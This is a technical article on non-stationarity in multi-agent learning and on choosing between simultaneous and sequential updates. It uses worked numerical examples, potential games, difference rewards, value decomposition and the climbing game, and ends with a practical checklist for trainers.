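# Non-stationarity in multi-agent learning and the choice between simultaneous and sequential updates

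## Why each learner's target moves when the others learn

Multi-agent learning is the training of several decision-makers in a shared environment. Researchers use it for teams of simulated robots, players in computer games and populations of candidate solutions that evolve side by side. The payoff of one learner's action depends on what the other learners do, and their behaviour changes during training, so an action that is best now may be a poor one later. Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, call learning a best response to such changing behaviour the key challenge of the field.

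A learner's effective environment changes when the other learners change their policies, a difficulty usually called non-stationarity. A trainer who controls all the learners can influence it through the update schedule, which determines whether they all change together or one after another.

### Learners, policies and best responses

A learner is whatever the trainer adjusts as one unit, whether that is an agent, its policy, or a population evolving that policy. A policy is the rule by which a learner chooses actions. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) represents it as a function that gives the probability of each action in each state, and distinguishes it from the learning algorithm, the procedure that changes the policy from experience. A policy is non-stationary while a learning algorithm is still adjusting it, even if every version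 of it is deterministic. Randomness alone does not make a policy non-stationary, so a policy that flips a coin before every move is stationary as long as the odds stay the same.

Individual fitness is the score that one learner trains to raise. For learner i, it is Fᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ), where πᵢ is the learner's own policy and π₋ᵢ denotes the policies of all the others. Joint fitness, F, is the score of the whole set of policies. In the simplest cooperative case, every learner trains directly on F.

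A best response is the policy that maximises a learner's individual fitness while the others' policies stay fixed:

BRᵢ(π₋ᵢ) = the πᵢ that maximises Fᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

The difficulty arises because π₋ᵢ appears on the left-hand side of the formula. If only one agent learns, its environment is static and it has one best policy to find, but when others learn too, its best policy depends on theirs. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the same dependence among agents that evolve together, where the behaviour of some affects the fitness of others, so each individual's fitness landscape shifts as the populations evolve.

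### The problem that one learner faces

Most of the theory of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) concerns a single learner in a Markov decision process. This process has states s, actions a, a reward function, and a transition rule T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state s′. Outcomes may be random, but their probabilities depend only on the current state and action and do not change over time.

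Convergence proofs rely on that last property. Q-learning, for example, keeps an estimate of the long-run reward of each action in each state. With finitely many states and actions, it provably reaches the optimal values if it tries every action in every state infinitely often and its step sizes meet certain conditions. Maisonhaute and colleagues require the step sizes to sum to infinity and their squares to sum to a finite number. The steps must shrink, though not too fast, so that the estimate averages over more and more experience. This averaging helps only when old and new experience are samples of the same quantity.

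Now add a second learner. The transition rule becomes T(s′ | s, a, b) and learner 1's expected reward becomes r(s, a, b), where b is learner 2's action. Suppose learner 2 keeps a fixed policy π₂ that depends only on the state. Learner 1 can then average over b:

T₁(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π₂(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b)

r₁(s, a) = Σ_b π₂(b | s) · r(s, a, b)

The left-hand sides do not depend on b or on time. T₁ and r₁ therefore define a stationary decision process for one learner, the induced single-learner problem, and any algorithm that works for one learner works here. But if learner 2 updates π₂, the weights in both sums change, and learner 1 faces a new process with new transitions and rewards.

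The transition probabilities one learner faces can change because another learner's behavior changes. For example, a heavy door might open only when two robots push at once. If robot 2 pushes one time in ten, robot 1's push opens the door with probability 0.1. If robot 2 pushes nine times in ten after some training, robot 1's push opens the door with probability 0.9, even though the door is as heavy as before.

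*Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhong, Kuba and colleagues, 2023) describes a game in which two learners each choose 0 or 1. They earn a shared reward of 2 if their choices differ, 0 if both choose 0, and −1 if both choose 1. Let q be the probability that learner 2 chooses 1. Learner 1 then expects 2q from choosing 0 and 2(1 − q) − q, or 2 − 3q, from choosing 1. The two are equal at q = 0.4. Learner 1's best response is always to choose 1 when q is below 0.4, and always to choose 0 when q is above it. A small change in learner 2's behavior that moves q across 0.4 therefore reverses learner 1's best response, even though the reward table stays the same.

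*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the objective environment from an agent's perspective environment. The objective environment consists of the rules and rewards. The perspective environment also includes the other agents' policies and the rules by which those policies change. An agent's expected score can therefore change even when the objective environment and the agent's own policy stay the same.

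Convergence proofs for single-learner algorithms assume fixed transitions and rewards, so their guarantees no longer hold under this non-stationarity. Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019) report in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that a learner that optimises as if its environment were stationary may fail to converge, except in several special settings, but that such learners can perform satisfactorily in practice.

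This non-stationarity also differs from the kind found in single-learner problems, where the environment itself changes. *Multi-Agent Informational Learning Processes* (2020) cites the example of elevator control, where conditions vary over a day or a week. Models built for such cases assume a few background conditions and rare switches between them. Neither assumption suits learners that train together, because every combination of the others' policies is a separate condition and switches may happen at every update.

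The drift also depends on what the learner itself does. The other learners adapt to its behavior, so their current policies depend on past play that the current state may not reveal. *The world of Independent learners is not Markovian* sets out formal conditions under which this happens and the current state and action are no longer enough to predict what comes next. *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes training as a Markov chain of joint policies, in which the learners' update rules produce each set of policies from the previous one. Someone who tracked all the policies at once could therefore find fixed rules for how they change, even though the environment appears to keep changing to a learner that tracks only itself.

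### A worked example with two learners

Let one learner control a number x and another a number y, and let both train on the same joint fitness:

F(x, y) = −x²/2 − y²/2 + cxy, with |c| below 1

The constant c sets how strongly the learners depend on each other. When |c| is below 1, F has a single peak, at x = y = 0, where its value is 0. With y held fixed, the slope of F in x is −x + cy, which is zero at x = cy, so this is the first learner's best response. By symmetry, the second learner's best response is y = cx.

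Rewriting F shows what the first learner has in front of it:

F(x, y) = −(x − cy)²/2 − (1 − c²)y²/2

For any fixed y, this is a parabola in x whose top, the learner's target, is at x = cy. When y increases by one unit, the top shifts by c units and its height changes, but the parabola keeps its shape. The target moves in the same direction as y if c is positive and in the opposite direction if c is negative. If c = 0, the target never moves, so there is no non-stationarity.

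When c = 0.8 and y starts at 10, the first learner's target is x = 8. If the first learner reaches that target and the second learner then moves to its own best response, y = 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, the first learner's target becomes x = 0.8 × 6.4 = 5.12. The first learner is now 2.88 away from its target, even though it has not moved from 8.

F, the team's objective, stays fixed. The pair (8, 6.4) scores −11.52 before, during and after training, and F's maximum stays in the same place. Only each learner's view of F changes. The first learner works on the slice of F at the current value of y, and that slice changes when the second learner updates y. Calling this a "changing environment" easily obscures the fact that the objective is fixed, and a trainer who forgets that may look for a fault in the task when there is none.

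Moving slices can mislead a learner that works by trial and error. Suppose the first learner tries x = 8 while y is 10 and scores −18. Later it tries x = 9, when y has moved to 6.4, and scores −14.9, so 9 looks better than 8. But 8 is better at both values of y. When y is 10, 8 scores −18 and 9 scores −18.5; when y is 6.4, 8 scores −11.52 and 9 scores −14.9. The score improved only because the other learner changed y, but the first learner credits its own change in x.

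The targets in this example can stop moving. The lines x = cy and y = cx cross only at the origin, where each learner is at its best response to the other and F is at its maximum. In games of conflict, the targets are not guaranteed to settle. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of repeated rock-paper-scissors, in which one player leans towards paper, the other learns to favour scissors, the first adapts to that, and the cycle may continue without end. The players have no common F, so their changing objectives are not slices of a single function with a fixed maximum.

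### Three choices that make up a schedule

A trainer must make three separate decisions before "updating in turn" or "updating simultaneously" describes a definite procedure.

**Order.** In a simultaneous update all learners change together, and each computes its change from the same old set of policies. Evolutionary computation calls this parallel. In an update in turn, one learner changes while the rest stay fixed, then the next learner changes with the first one's new policy already in place. Other names are sequential and alternating. With full best responses in the two-number example, a round of each looks like this:

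- simultaneous: new x = c × old y, and new y = c × old x
- in turn: new x = c × old y, and new y = c × new x

*Dealing With Non-stationarity in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nekoei, Badrinaaraayanan et al., 2023) points out that in a linear example like this one, the two rules are the same as the classical Jacobi and Gauss-Seidel methods, which solve systems of linear equations by repeated substitution.

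**Distance.** A learner may go all the way to its best response before anyone else moves, or it may take one small step towards it. With neural networks an exact best response is out of reach, as Nekoei and colleagues note, so learners approximate it by following noisy estimates of the gradient, the direction in which fitness rises fastest. In the two-number example a gradient step of size η changes x by η(cy − x), and η = 1 happens to give the full best response. Starting from x = y = 10 with c = 0.8, one round leads to the following pairs (x, y):

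| Distance per update | Simultaneous | In turn |
|---|---|---|
| Full best response | (8, 8) | (8, 6.4) |
| One gradient step, η = 0.1 | (9.8, 9.8) | (9.8, 9.784) |

The gap between the two orders is 1.6 in the upper row and 0.016 in the lower one. A step one tenth as long makes the gap in a single round a hundred times smaller, because the first learner moves less and the second learner also reacts less to that move. Small steps require more rounds, so the total difference over a training run shrinks by a smaller factor. A finding about full best responses therefore need not hold for small gradient steps.

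A turn can also consist of many small steps. Nekoei and colleagues describe a switching period, for instance 100 training steps, after which the next learner takes over. They treat the schedule as a choice of learning rates for the waiting learners. A rate of zero makes the updates sequential, the same rate as the active learner makes them simultaneous, and rates in between give intermediate schedules.

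Learners estimate their updates from recorded play, and the trainer can collect a fresh batch before each learner's update or let them all share one. *Order Matters* (Wang, Tian et al., 2023) classifies algorithms by this choice as well as by update order. Fresh batches make each update in turn a true single-learner problem, but each of the n learners then uses only 1/n of the samples. A shared batch avoids this waste, but every learner after the first trains on records of teammates who have since changed.

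Reusing old data can cancel the effect of updating in turn. In the example, suppose x moves from 10 to 8 and the second learner then updates from data gathered while x was still 10. Without a correction, it aims for 0.8 × 10 = 8 instead of 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, and the pair lands on (8, 8), the same result as a simultaneous update. Algorithms that update in turn from a shared batch therefore need some way to account for the policies that have already changed, and they differ in how well they do it.

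The vocabulary can mislead in other ways. Huh and Mohapatra (2023), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, use "sequential" and "simultaneous" for the timing of actions, so chess players move sequentially and footballers simultaneously. The timing of actions doesn't determine the timing of updates, since a trainer could update two chess programs together or a football team one player at a time. Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *GRASP*, distinguish sequential execution from sequential updates. The meaning of "independent learning" also varies. Zhang and colleagues call a learner independent if it treats its environment as stationary, whereas Nekoei and colleagues use the phrase for a scheme in which the learners also update concurrently.

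### Two opposite recommendations

Neither sequential nor simultaneous updating removes non-stationarity over a whole training run. When learners update sequentially, each has a stationary problem during its own turn, but the problem changes between turns. With simultaneous updates, all learners respond to the same set of policies, which has changed by the time their updates take effect.

Researchers have nonetheless recommended both sequential and simultaneous updates as the remedy for non-stationarity. *HCPO* (2025) describes sequential updating as a widely investigated answer. Zhong and colleagues favour it because learners that change together cannot take account of one another's changes and may work against each other. Wang and colleagues also blame simultaneous updates for the problem. Nekoei and colleagues prove a convergence result for agents that take turns learning full best responses,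 but they add that the method can be slow because only one agent learns at a time. *Cooperative guidance of multiple missiles* (2022), which trains its controllers by evolution, concludes instead that all populations should evolve at the same time, because an optimum found by one population is easily broken when the others evolve after it.

Zhou and colleagues are satisfied with neither simultaneous nor sequential updates. They call the stationarity that updating in turn provides "fragmented and discontinuous", and they propose that learners share information about their gradients while still updating together. The disagreement is partly about whether the harm comes from changes that happen while a learner is computing its update or from later changes that make the result out of date. A trainer has to weigh both against the time spent waiting and the data required, and the balance may well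 differ between tasks.

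## Checking that individual and joint fitness agree

The case for evolving all populations at once in *Cooperative guidance of multiple missiles* starts from two statements about fitness. With F for joint fitness and Fᵢ for the individual fitness of learner i, they are:

- maximiser of F = (maximiser of F₁, …, maximiser of Fₙ)
- (maximiser of F₁, …, maximiser of Fₙ) ≠ maximiser of F

Taken literally, the two statements contradict each other, because an equation holds in both directions. According to the paper, one population may reach its best score while the others are still poor. Both statements can then be true if each population's best policy depends on the policies of the others. The two formulas write Fᵢ as a function of learner i's own policy only, but a later formula in the paper also includes the neighbours' parameters. If Fᵢ depended on πᵢ alone, each learner would have a fixed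 target and the update schedule would hardly matter.

"Individual optimum" therefore has to mean a best response to the partners' current policies, and the statements become:

- In a joint optimum, every policy is a best response to the others.
- Policies that are all best responses to one another need not form a joint optimum.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies that are best responses to one another. When all learners share one fitness, it is the same as an agent-by-agent optimum, where no learner can improve that fitness by changing only its own policy. Both statements concern where the optima lie, not how learners reach them, so the paper needs a separate argument to get from them to simultaneous updating.

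### Does a joint optimum consist of best responses?

When all learners share one fitness F, the set of policies with the highest F is always also one where no learner can raise F by changing its own policy alone. If a learner could, the changed set would have a higher F, which contradicts the assumption that the original set had the highest.

With separate fitnesses the claim can fail, and the prisoner's dilemma is the standard case. Each of two learners cooperates or defects, and the cells give the row learner's score and then the column learner's:

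| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let joint fitness be the sum of the two scores. Mutual cooperation has the highest joint fitness, 6. But a learner whose partner cooperates gets 5 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating, so neither learner's policy is a best response to the other's. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium and has the lowest joint fitness in the table. Learners that start from mutual cooperation and play best responses reach mutual defection in one simultaneous round or two sequential turns. Changing the update schedule can't fix this, because each learner is maximizing its own score rather than the sum.

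### Potential games

A potential game is one in which a single function v, the potential, tracks every learner's incentive to change alone. In the exact version, which Monderer and Shapley introduced in 1996, a change of policy by learner i alters Fᵢ and v by the same amount. Ui (2006), in *Discrete Concavity for Potential Games*, lists weaker versions too. All of them guarantee that a maximiser of v is a Nash equilibrium, but they differ in what happens when a learner takes only part of the way to its best response:

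| Version | Relation when learner i changes alone | Does any gain in Fᵢ also raise v? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Fᵢ and v change by the same amount | Yes, equally |
| Ordinal | Fᵢ rises exactly when v rises | Yes |
| Best-response | Fᵢ and v have the same maximisers | Not necessarily |
| Pseudo-potential | Every maximiser of v also maximises Fᵢ, which may have others | Not necessarily |

A trainer who uses small gradient steps should therefore want one of the upper two rows.

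*Potential Games* (Yildiz, 2024) lists the prisoner's dilemma as a potential game and notes that such games can contain considerable conflict. For the scores above, a potential is 0 for mutual cooperation, 2 when one learner defects, and 3 for mutual defection, since the first learner to defect gains 2 and the second gains 1. This potential is highest at mutual defection, where the sum of scores is lowest. A trainer needs the joint fitness F itself to be a potential for the individual fitnesses. The existence of some potential shows only that the learners are climbing a common function, which may not be the one the trainer cares about.

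### Difference rewards

A difference reward makes F an exact potential by construction. Each learner's score is the team's score minus the score the team would have had without that learner:

Dᵢ = F(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − F(without i, π₋ᵢ)

The subtracted term does not contain πᵢ, so any change in πᵢ alters Dᵢ and F equally. In many tasks a learner cannot be removed, so a fixed default policy replaces it. In the prisoner's dilemma with defection as the default, a learner scores 6 − 5 = 1 for cooperating with a cooperator, 5 − 2 = 3 for cooperating with a defector, and 0 for defecting against either. Cooperation is therefore the best response to either action, and mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium.

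This requires one extra evaluation of the team per learner, with that learner removed. The guarantee fails if the trainer removes the learner only from the last step after its earlier actions have moved its teammates into different positions, because the subtracted term then still contains its influence.

Difference rewards do not remove non-stationarity. In the two-number example, if x = 0 represents the first learner's absence, its difference reward is D₁ = −x²/2 + cxy. The term involving only y is gone, but cxy remains, so the first learner's target still moves with y.

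### The individual-global-max condition

Value decomposition is a family of reinforcement-learning methods that learn an estimate of the team's long-run reward, Q_tot, by combining separate estimates Q₁, …, Qₙ. Each Qᵢ depends only on what agent i has observed and on its own action. The individual-global-max condition, as Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monotonicity*, define it, is:

maximiser of Q_tot = (maximiser of Q₁, …, maximiser of Qₙ)

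This equality has the same form as the first of the missile equations. But no Qᵢ takes a partner's current action as an input, so the equality holds in both directions and doesn't have to be interpreted in terms of best responses. If each agent picks its own best action, together they pick the best joint action for the team.

Two designs satisfy the condition. The simpler one adds the individual estimates Qᵢ to get Q_tot. The other combines them with a mixing network constrained so that Q_tot never falls when some Qᵢ rises. *Learning Who Talks to Whom* (2026) sketches why this suffices. Switching one agent to the action with its highest Qᵢ cannot lower Q_tot, so switching every agent in turn gives a result at least as good as any starting joint action. *Bridging MARL to SARL* (2026) shows that with a sum, the search takes as many evaluations as the agents have actions in total, while a joint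 search takes the product of their action counts. For ten agents with five actions each, that is 50 evaluations instead of 9,765,625.

Hu and colleagues point out that the chosen joint action is optimal with respect to the learned Q_tot. The condition makes the agents' estimates agree with the team's estimate, but the team's estimate may still be wrong. This is especially likely with a monotone mixing network, which ranks each agent's actions the same way whatever its partners do, because in many tasks the right ranking depends on the partners' actions.

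### Best responses can stop short

Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, introduced a small example of such a task, the climbing game. Two learners each choose one of three actions and both receive the number in the cell:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Row 2** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
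| **Row 3** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Because the learners share the same fitness, each learner's action at the joint optimum, which yields 11, is a best response to the other's. The same is true of the pair of actions that yields 7. If only the row learner changes its action from that pair, the fitness falls to −30 or 0, and if only the column learner does, it falls to −30 or 6.

Suppose play starts in row 3 and column 3, where the payoff is 5. If the learners update in turn and the row learner goes first, it moves to row 2, which raises the payoff to 6. The column learner then moves to column 2, which raises it to 7, and neither moves again. If they update simultaneously, the row learner moves to row 2 while the column learner stays, since 5 is the best it can get against row 3. They reach 7 in the next round. Both schedules produce the sequence 5, 6, 7.

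Learners have a reason to start at 5. Against a partner that picks at random, row 3 averages 1.67 and the other rows about −6, and column 3 is likewise the best column. In Claus and Boutilier's experiment, learners that explored widely at first and gradually less over time settled on the cell worth 5, then moved through 6 to 7 and stayed there. Learners that could see each other's actions followed much the same course as learners that could not. Claus and Boutilier also give conditions under which such learners almost surely reach an equilibrium, though not necessarily the best one. *QSIM* (2026) still uses the game as a test, but it mistakenly describes the cell worth 5 as a local optimum, when one learner can improve on it by changing only its own action.

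The two schedules give different results from other starting cells. When the learners take full best responses in turn, they reach 11 from three of the nine cells and 7 from the other six, whichever learner goes first. When they take best responses simultaneously, they reach 11 only if they start there, reach 7 from four cells, and from the remaining four end up switching forever between the two cells worth −30. Updating in turn does better here, but it still misses the joint optimum from most starting cells.

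Wiegand (2003), in *An Analysis of Cooperative Coevolutionary Algorithms*, proves a result of this kind for populations. The task is to find a string of n ones under a "trap" function, which gives that string the highest score but scores every other string higher the more zeros it has. Wiegand splits the string among at least four populations, each of which keeps one candidate and accepts a mutated copy if the complete solution scores no worse. With a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows, the algorithm never finds the optimum. At least two populations almost always start without their full block of ones, and completing either block alone lowers the score. Wiegand proves this both for updating in turn and for updating in parallel. Updating in parallel does not help because each population still judges its own change against the others' old candidates, and so rejects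 its part of the joint change needed to reach the optimum.

Hu and colleagues report a more encouraging result for value decomposition without a monotone mixing network. They argue that when agents mostly take their currently preferred actions, solutions that violate the individual-global-max condition are unstable, so training moves away from them. In their experiments on matrix games, such learners reliably found the best joint action. However, the proof assumes that from any inferior joint action, some single agent can improve the reward by switching actions. This is false for the joint action with reward 7 in the climbing game, so the theorem does not cover the case where a guarantee would be most valuable, and only experiments support the claim there.

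### When an agent-by-agent optimum is a joint optimum

Individual and joint fitness agree if joint fitness is separable, meaning it is a sum of terms that each depend on only one learner's policy. Each learner then has a best policy regardless of what its partners do, and these policies together maximise the sum. Separability isn't necessary, though. Wiegand found that interactions between populations do not by themselves make a problem hard for coevolution. The difficulty arises when changing the parts separately has the opposite effect on fitness from changing them together, as in the trap function.

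A more widely useful condition is that F be concave and smooth. Concave means that the score at the midpoint between any two sets of policies is at least the average of their scores; smooth means here that F has a well-defined slope in every direction, with no kinks. For numbers x₁, …, xₙ, one per learner, a smooth concave function lies below its tangent plane:

F(z) ≤ F(x) + Σᵢ (slope of F in xᵢ) · (zᵢ − xᵢ)

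If x is an agent-by-agent optimum, each slope is zero unless xᵢ is at an end of its permitted range, where the slope may point outwards. No term in the sum can then be positive, so F(z) is at most F(x) for every z. Ui traces this result to work by Radner in 1962 and Neyman in 1997.

Nekoei and colleagues mention concavity as a condition that closes the gap but leave out smoothness. The following function on the unit square shows why it matters:

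F(x, y) = x + y − 2|x − y|

F is concave, and its maximum is 2, at x = y = 1. At any point with x = y below 1, raising x alone by a small amount d adds d to the score but also subtracts 2d, and lowering x by d loses 3d. The same holds for y, so neither learner can improve the score alone, even though they would gain 2d by both moving up by d. This happens because F has a kink along the whole diagonal, so its slopes in x and y do not define a tangent plane there. Starting from (0.2, 0.9), learners that update in turn stop at (0.9, 0.9) with a score of 1.8 if the first learner moves first, and at (0.2, 0.2) with a score of 0.4 if the second does. If both make their best responses simultaneously, they swap the values 0.2 and 0.9 forever.

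Smoothness without concavity also does not guarantee that mutual best responses maximize F. In the two-number example with c = 1.2, x = y = 0 is a pair of mutual best responses with a score of 0, yet (10, 10) scores 20. Inspecting each learner's slice would not reveal the problem, because each slice is still a parabola with one peak. F has to be concave in all the policies jointly. The learners must also be free to choose independently. Suppose F is x + 2y, where both numbers are non-negative and share a budget of x + y ≤ 1. At (1, 0), neither learner can improve the score of 1 alone, although (0, 1) scores 2.

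Choices that come in whole steps need a different test. Ui gives an example where the potential is a strictly concave function of two numbers between 0 and 1, and the only equilibrium is at its maximum. When each player may choose only 0 or 1, both (0, 0) and (1, 1) are equilibria, with scores of 0 and −1/6. Ui's larger midpoint property compares any two joint choices that are two single steps apart. The best point halfway between them must score more than the lower-scoring choice, or at least as much if both choices score the same. If this holds for every such pair, every equilibrium maximises the potential. The climbing game fails this test because both cells halfway between those scoring 11 and 7 have a score of −30.

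Neural network training seldom meets any of these conditions, because the score is generally not concave in the networks' weights. Separate updates can therefore be expected to reach an agent-by-agent optimum at best.

### Relative overgeneralisation

Having a second equilibrium is not the only obstacle. Learners may also feel a steady pull towards it, away from the joint optimum, because the policies that belong to it do tolerably well with many partners. Wiegand calls this relative overgeneralisation. Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, illustrate it with another shared-reward game:

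| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **b** | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| **c** | 0 | 6 | 7 |

The best joint choice is for both learners to play a. But against a random partner, actions a, b and c average 3.33, 3.67 and 4.33, so learners that choose by average reward drift towards c. If the partner plays a with probability p and splits the rest evenly, a has a higher average than c only when p exceeds about 0.39. Random play starts p at 0.33, and each learner's move towards c lowers p for the other, which strengthens the drift. Heavy exploration therefore does not solve the problem, because it keeps partners close to random.

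The usual remedy is to score a policy by its best result over several partners instead of its average. With every partner tried, a scores 10, c 7 and b 6, and the ranking is right. In the climbing game the same rule favours row 1 and column 1. Usually a trainer can only sample partners, and then the number matters. These are the expected best scores in Wei and Luke's game when partners are drawn at random, independently of one another:

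| Partners per score | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.33 | 3.67 | 4.33 |
| 2 | 5.56 | 5.00 | 5.89 |
| 3 | 7.04 | 5.52 | 6.48 |

Three partners are enough here because one in three is right. If only one in a hundred were right, three draws would include it about 3 per cent of the time. The way partners are chosen therefore matters as much as the number tried.

The experimental evidence for the remedy is mixed. On a hard test function whose interacting parts were in different populations, Wiegand found that scoring by the best of several results beat scoring by the average or the worst. When the interacting parts were in the same population, the three rules did equally well. *Large Scale Empirical Analysis of Cooperative Coevolution* (Luke, Sullivan and Abidi, 2011) compared one evaluation per score with the best of two on problems with 100 variables, halving either the population or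 the number of generations to offset the second evaluation. The second evaluation helped on several of the harder problems, mainly when there were many populations, but the gains were rarely large. Two evaluations may be too few, as in the middle row of the table, but the study does not test this.

Taking the best result also has drawbacks. Wei and Luke warn that when rewards are noisy, the highest score is often a lucky one. Their algorithm starts by favouring the best results and gradually shifts to the average, because they expect partners to act foolishly early in training and sensibly later. Panait, Tuyls and Luke (2008), in *Theoretical Advantages of Lenient Learners*, call learners lenient when they forgive low rewards caused by a teammate's mismatched action. A learner that takes only the best result also cannot choose between equally good optima. Claus and Boutilier tried this rule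 in a game with two cells worth 10 and penalties when the agents aimed for different ones, and it performed poorly. Weighting each best result by the estimated chance that the partner would play the matching action led the agents to one of the best cells every time.

Overgeneralisation can also be appropriate. If a policy must work with unfamiliar partners after training, its average fitness over many partners may be the right objective. In that case, the trainer should include that average in the joint fitness, so that the measure of success matches what the learners are maximising.

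### A checklist before choosing a schedule

1. **Write down F and every Fᵢ.** Record which policies each one depends on, and whether a learner's score comes from its current partners, an average over partners, or the best of several.
2. **Change one learner at a time.** From a range of joint policies, including good ones, alter a single policy and compare the changes in Fᵢ and F. Equal changes indicate an exact potential, and matching signs an ordinal one. If Fᵢ rises while F falls, switch to a shared or difference reward before comparing schedules.
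3. **Check learned values against real rewards.** With value decomposition, enumerate the joint actions in a small version of the task. See whether the agents' separate choices maximise Q_tot, and then whether they maximise the actual reward.
4. **Look for a guarantee.** If F is separable, or concave and smooth with independent choices, any agent-by-agent optimum the learners settle on is a joint optimum. It remains to choose a schedule that does settle.
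5. **Otherwise, search for traps.** At the end of a run, train each learner alone against fixed partners. If none improves, change pairs of learners together and restart from different policies. A higher score found this way means that the run stopped at an inferior agent-by-agent optimum.
6. **Rank policies by average and by best partner.** If the two rankings disagree near the top, relative overgeneralisation is a risk, and scoring by the best of several partners is worth its cost. With noisy rewards, repeat each pairing and average the repeats before taking the maximum.

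## Updating in turn, what it keeps and what it breaks

*Cooperative guidance of multiple missiles* argues against updating in turn on the grounds that an optimum reached alongside poor partners is "easy to be broken" when those partners evolve. If all populations evolve at once, each generation changes every policy a little, and the paper predicts that fitness values will vary only slightly.

The first part of this is right, since a learner's best response can change whenever its partners do. Whether the team has lost anything depends instead on whether the learners share one fitness.

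The argument also changes both the order of the updates and their size. It compares evolving one population to its optimum before the next one starts with evolving all of them together, one generation at a time. Small steps keep the shifts in fitness small whether the populations update in turn or simultaneously, so a trainer who wants little variance can take short turns instead of giving up turns altogether.

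### With a shared fitness, the team keeps its gains

Suppose two learners share the joint fitness F and start from policies π₁ and π₂. The first moves to its best response π₁′, and the second then moves to π₂′, its best response to π₁′. Then:

F(π₁, π₂) ≤ F(π₁′, π₂) ≤ F(π₁′, π₂′)

The first inequality holds because the first learner could have kept π₁, and the second because the second learner could have kept π₂. The same reasoning applies to any number of learners and to partial improvements, as long as no learner's change lowers F. The scores never fall, so they converge if F is bounded above.

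In the two-number example with c = 0.8, the team's score starts at −20 with x = y = 10, then rises to −18, −11.52, −7.37 and −4.72 over four successive turns. After the second turn, x = 8 is no longer a best response, but the team's score is 6.48 higher than before that turn, and the first learner can raise it further by changing x again.

Nekoei and colleagues use the term "sequential iterative best response" for agents taking turns to make full best responses. They trace the idea to fictitious play, a 1951 method for solving games, and prove that the team's performance converges.

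They also give an example in which simultaneous best responses diverge. Three agents each receive a noisy measurement of the same unknown number, which has mean 0 and variance 1. The noise has variance 0.5. Each agent multiplies its measurement by a weight, and the team's estimate is the average of the three results. The best response for one agent is a weight of 2 minus two thirds of the sum of the other two weights, and the best joint choice is 6/7 for everyone. If all weights start at 0, the mean squared errors are:

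| Rounds | Simultaneous | In turn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.67 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2.85 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 4.96 | 0.15 |

In the first simultaneous round, every agent raises its weight to 2 to make up for the other two, and the team overshoots. Each further round multiplies the difference between each weight and 6/7 by −4/3, so the weights move further away. When the agents update in turn, the second and third adjust to what the first has already done, and the error approaches its minimum of 1/7.

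Converging scores do not by themselves put the learners at an agent-by-agent optimum. If there are finitely many policies and a learner changes only when it strictly gains, the team can never return to an earlier set of policies. The changes must therefore run out, and they can run out only where no learner can gain alone. Without that rule, ties can cause trouble. Let three learners control x, y and z, each either 1 or −1, with the shared fitness:

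F = xy + yz + zx

If x, y and z start at (−1, 1, −1) and update in that order, both of x's choices score −1 because the other two numbers cancel. If x flips anyway, y and then z face the same tie, and if they also flip, the learners are back where they started after two rounds, still scoring −1. Yet y could have raised the score to 3 by flipping alone at the start. Nekoei and colleagues prove their result for two learners and state that the argument extends to any number, but this example is an exception. The problem is fixed if each learner keeps its policy unless another is strictly better. Then x stays at −1, y flips, and the team reaches 3 in the first round.

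Even with this rule, the guarantee covers only an agent-by-agent optimum, which may be an inferior one, as in the climbing game.

### From best responses to learning algorithms

In practice, learners have to estimate their best responses. *Multi-Agent Alternate Q-Learning* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) studies learners that take turns at Q-learning. It starts from independent Q-learning, where all agents gather experience and then all update, and moves the data-gathering step inside the loop over agents, so that the agents collect new experience before each learner's turn.

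Su and colleagues prove that the joint policy converges to a Nash equilibrium if, in every turn, the error in the learner's estimated values becomes small compared with the gap in value between the best action and the next best. The theorem also assumes that every agent has a single best action in every state, which rules out ties like those in the three-number example. For tasks with ties, they suggest adding a tiny random amount to the rewards.

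Their bound on the length of a turn is very conservative. With rewards of at most 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and a permitted error of 0.1, it requires 1,215 full passes over the value table per turn. In their smallest test, a randomly generated game with 30 states and three agents with five actions each, one pass per turn was enough.

In the experiments, both schedules used the same number of samples and the same number of updates per learner. With n agents, a learner therefore made n times as many updates per environment step during its turn as an independent learner would. In the small game, learners that took turns converged close to the joint optimum in under 100 steps, while independent learners took about 2,000 steps and ended with a lower return. Turn-taking also gave better final results in three navigation tasks and three simulated-robot tasks, although independent learners were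 ahead early in training in two of the navigation tasks. Both methods won every game on the easiest of three StarCraft combat maps, and turn-taking did better on the harder two.

Nekoei and colleagues obtained a less favourable result. They compared independent and sequential Q-learning on tasks from a 12-task benchmark and tuned the length of the turns. Sequential learning beat independent learning on some tasks, including a game of tag and a food-gathering task, but not consistently. It did worse than a third method in which the waiting agents keep learning at a lower rate. Differences in how the two studies allot updates may explain part of the gap. Nekoei and colleagues do not give a learner extra updates during its turn to make up for the wait, whereas learners in the study by Su and colleagues lose no updates by taking turns. The latter study is therefore a fairer test of non-stationarity,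 but not of training time.

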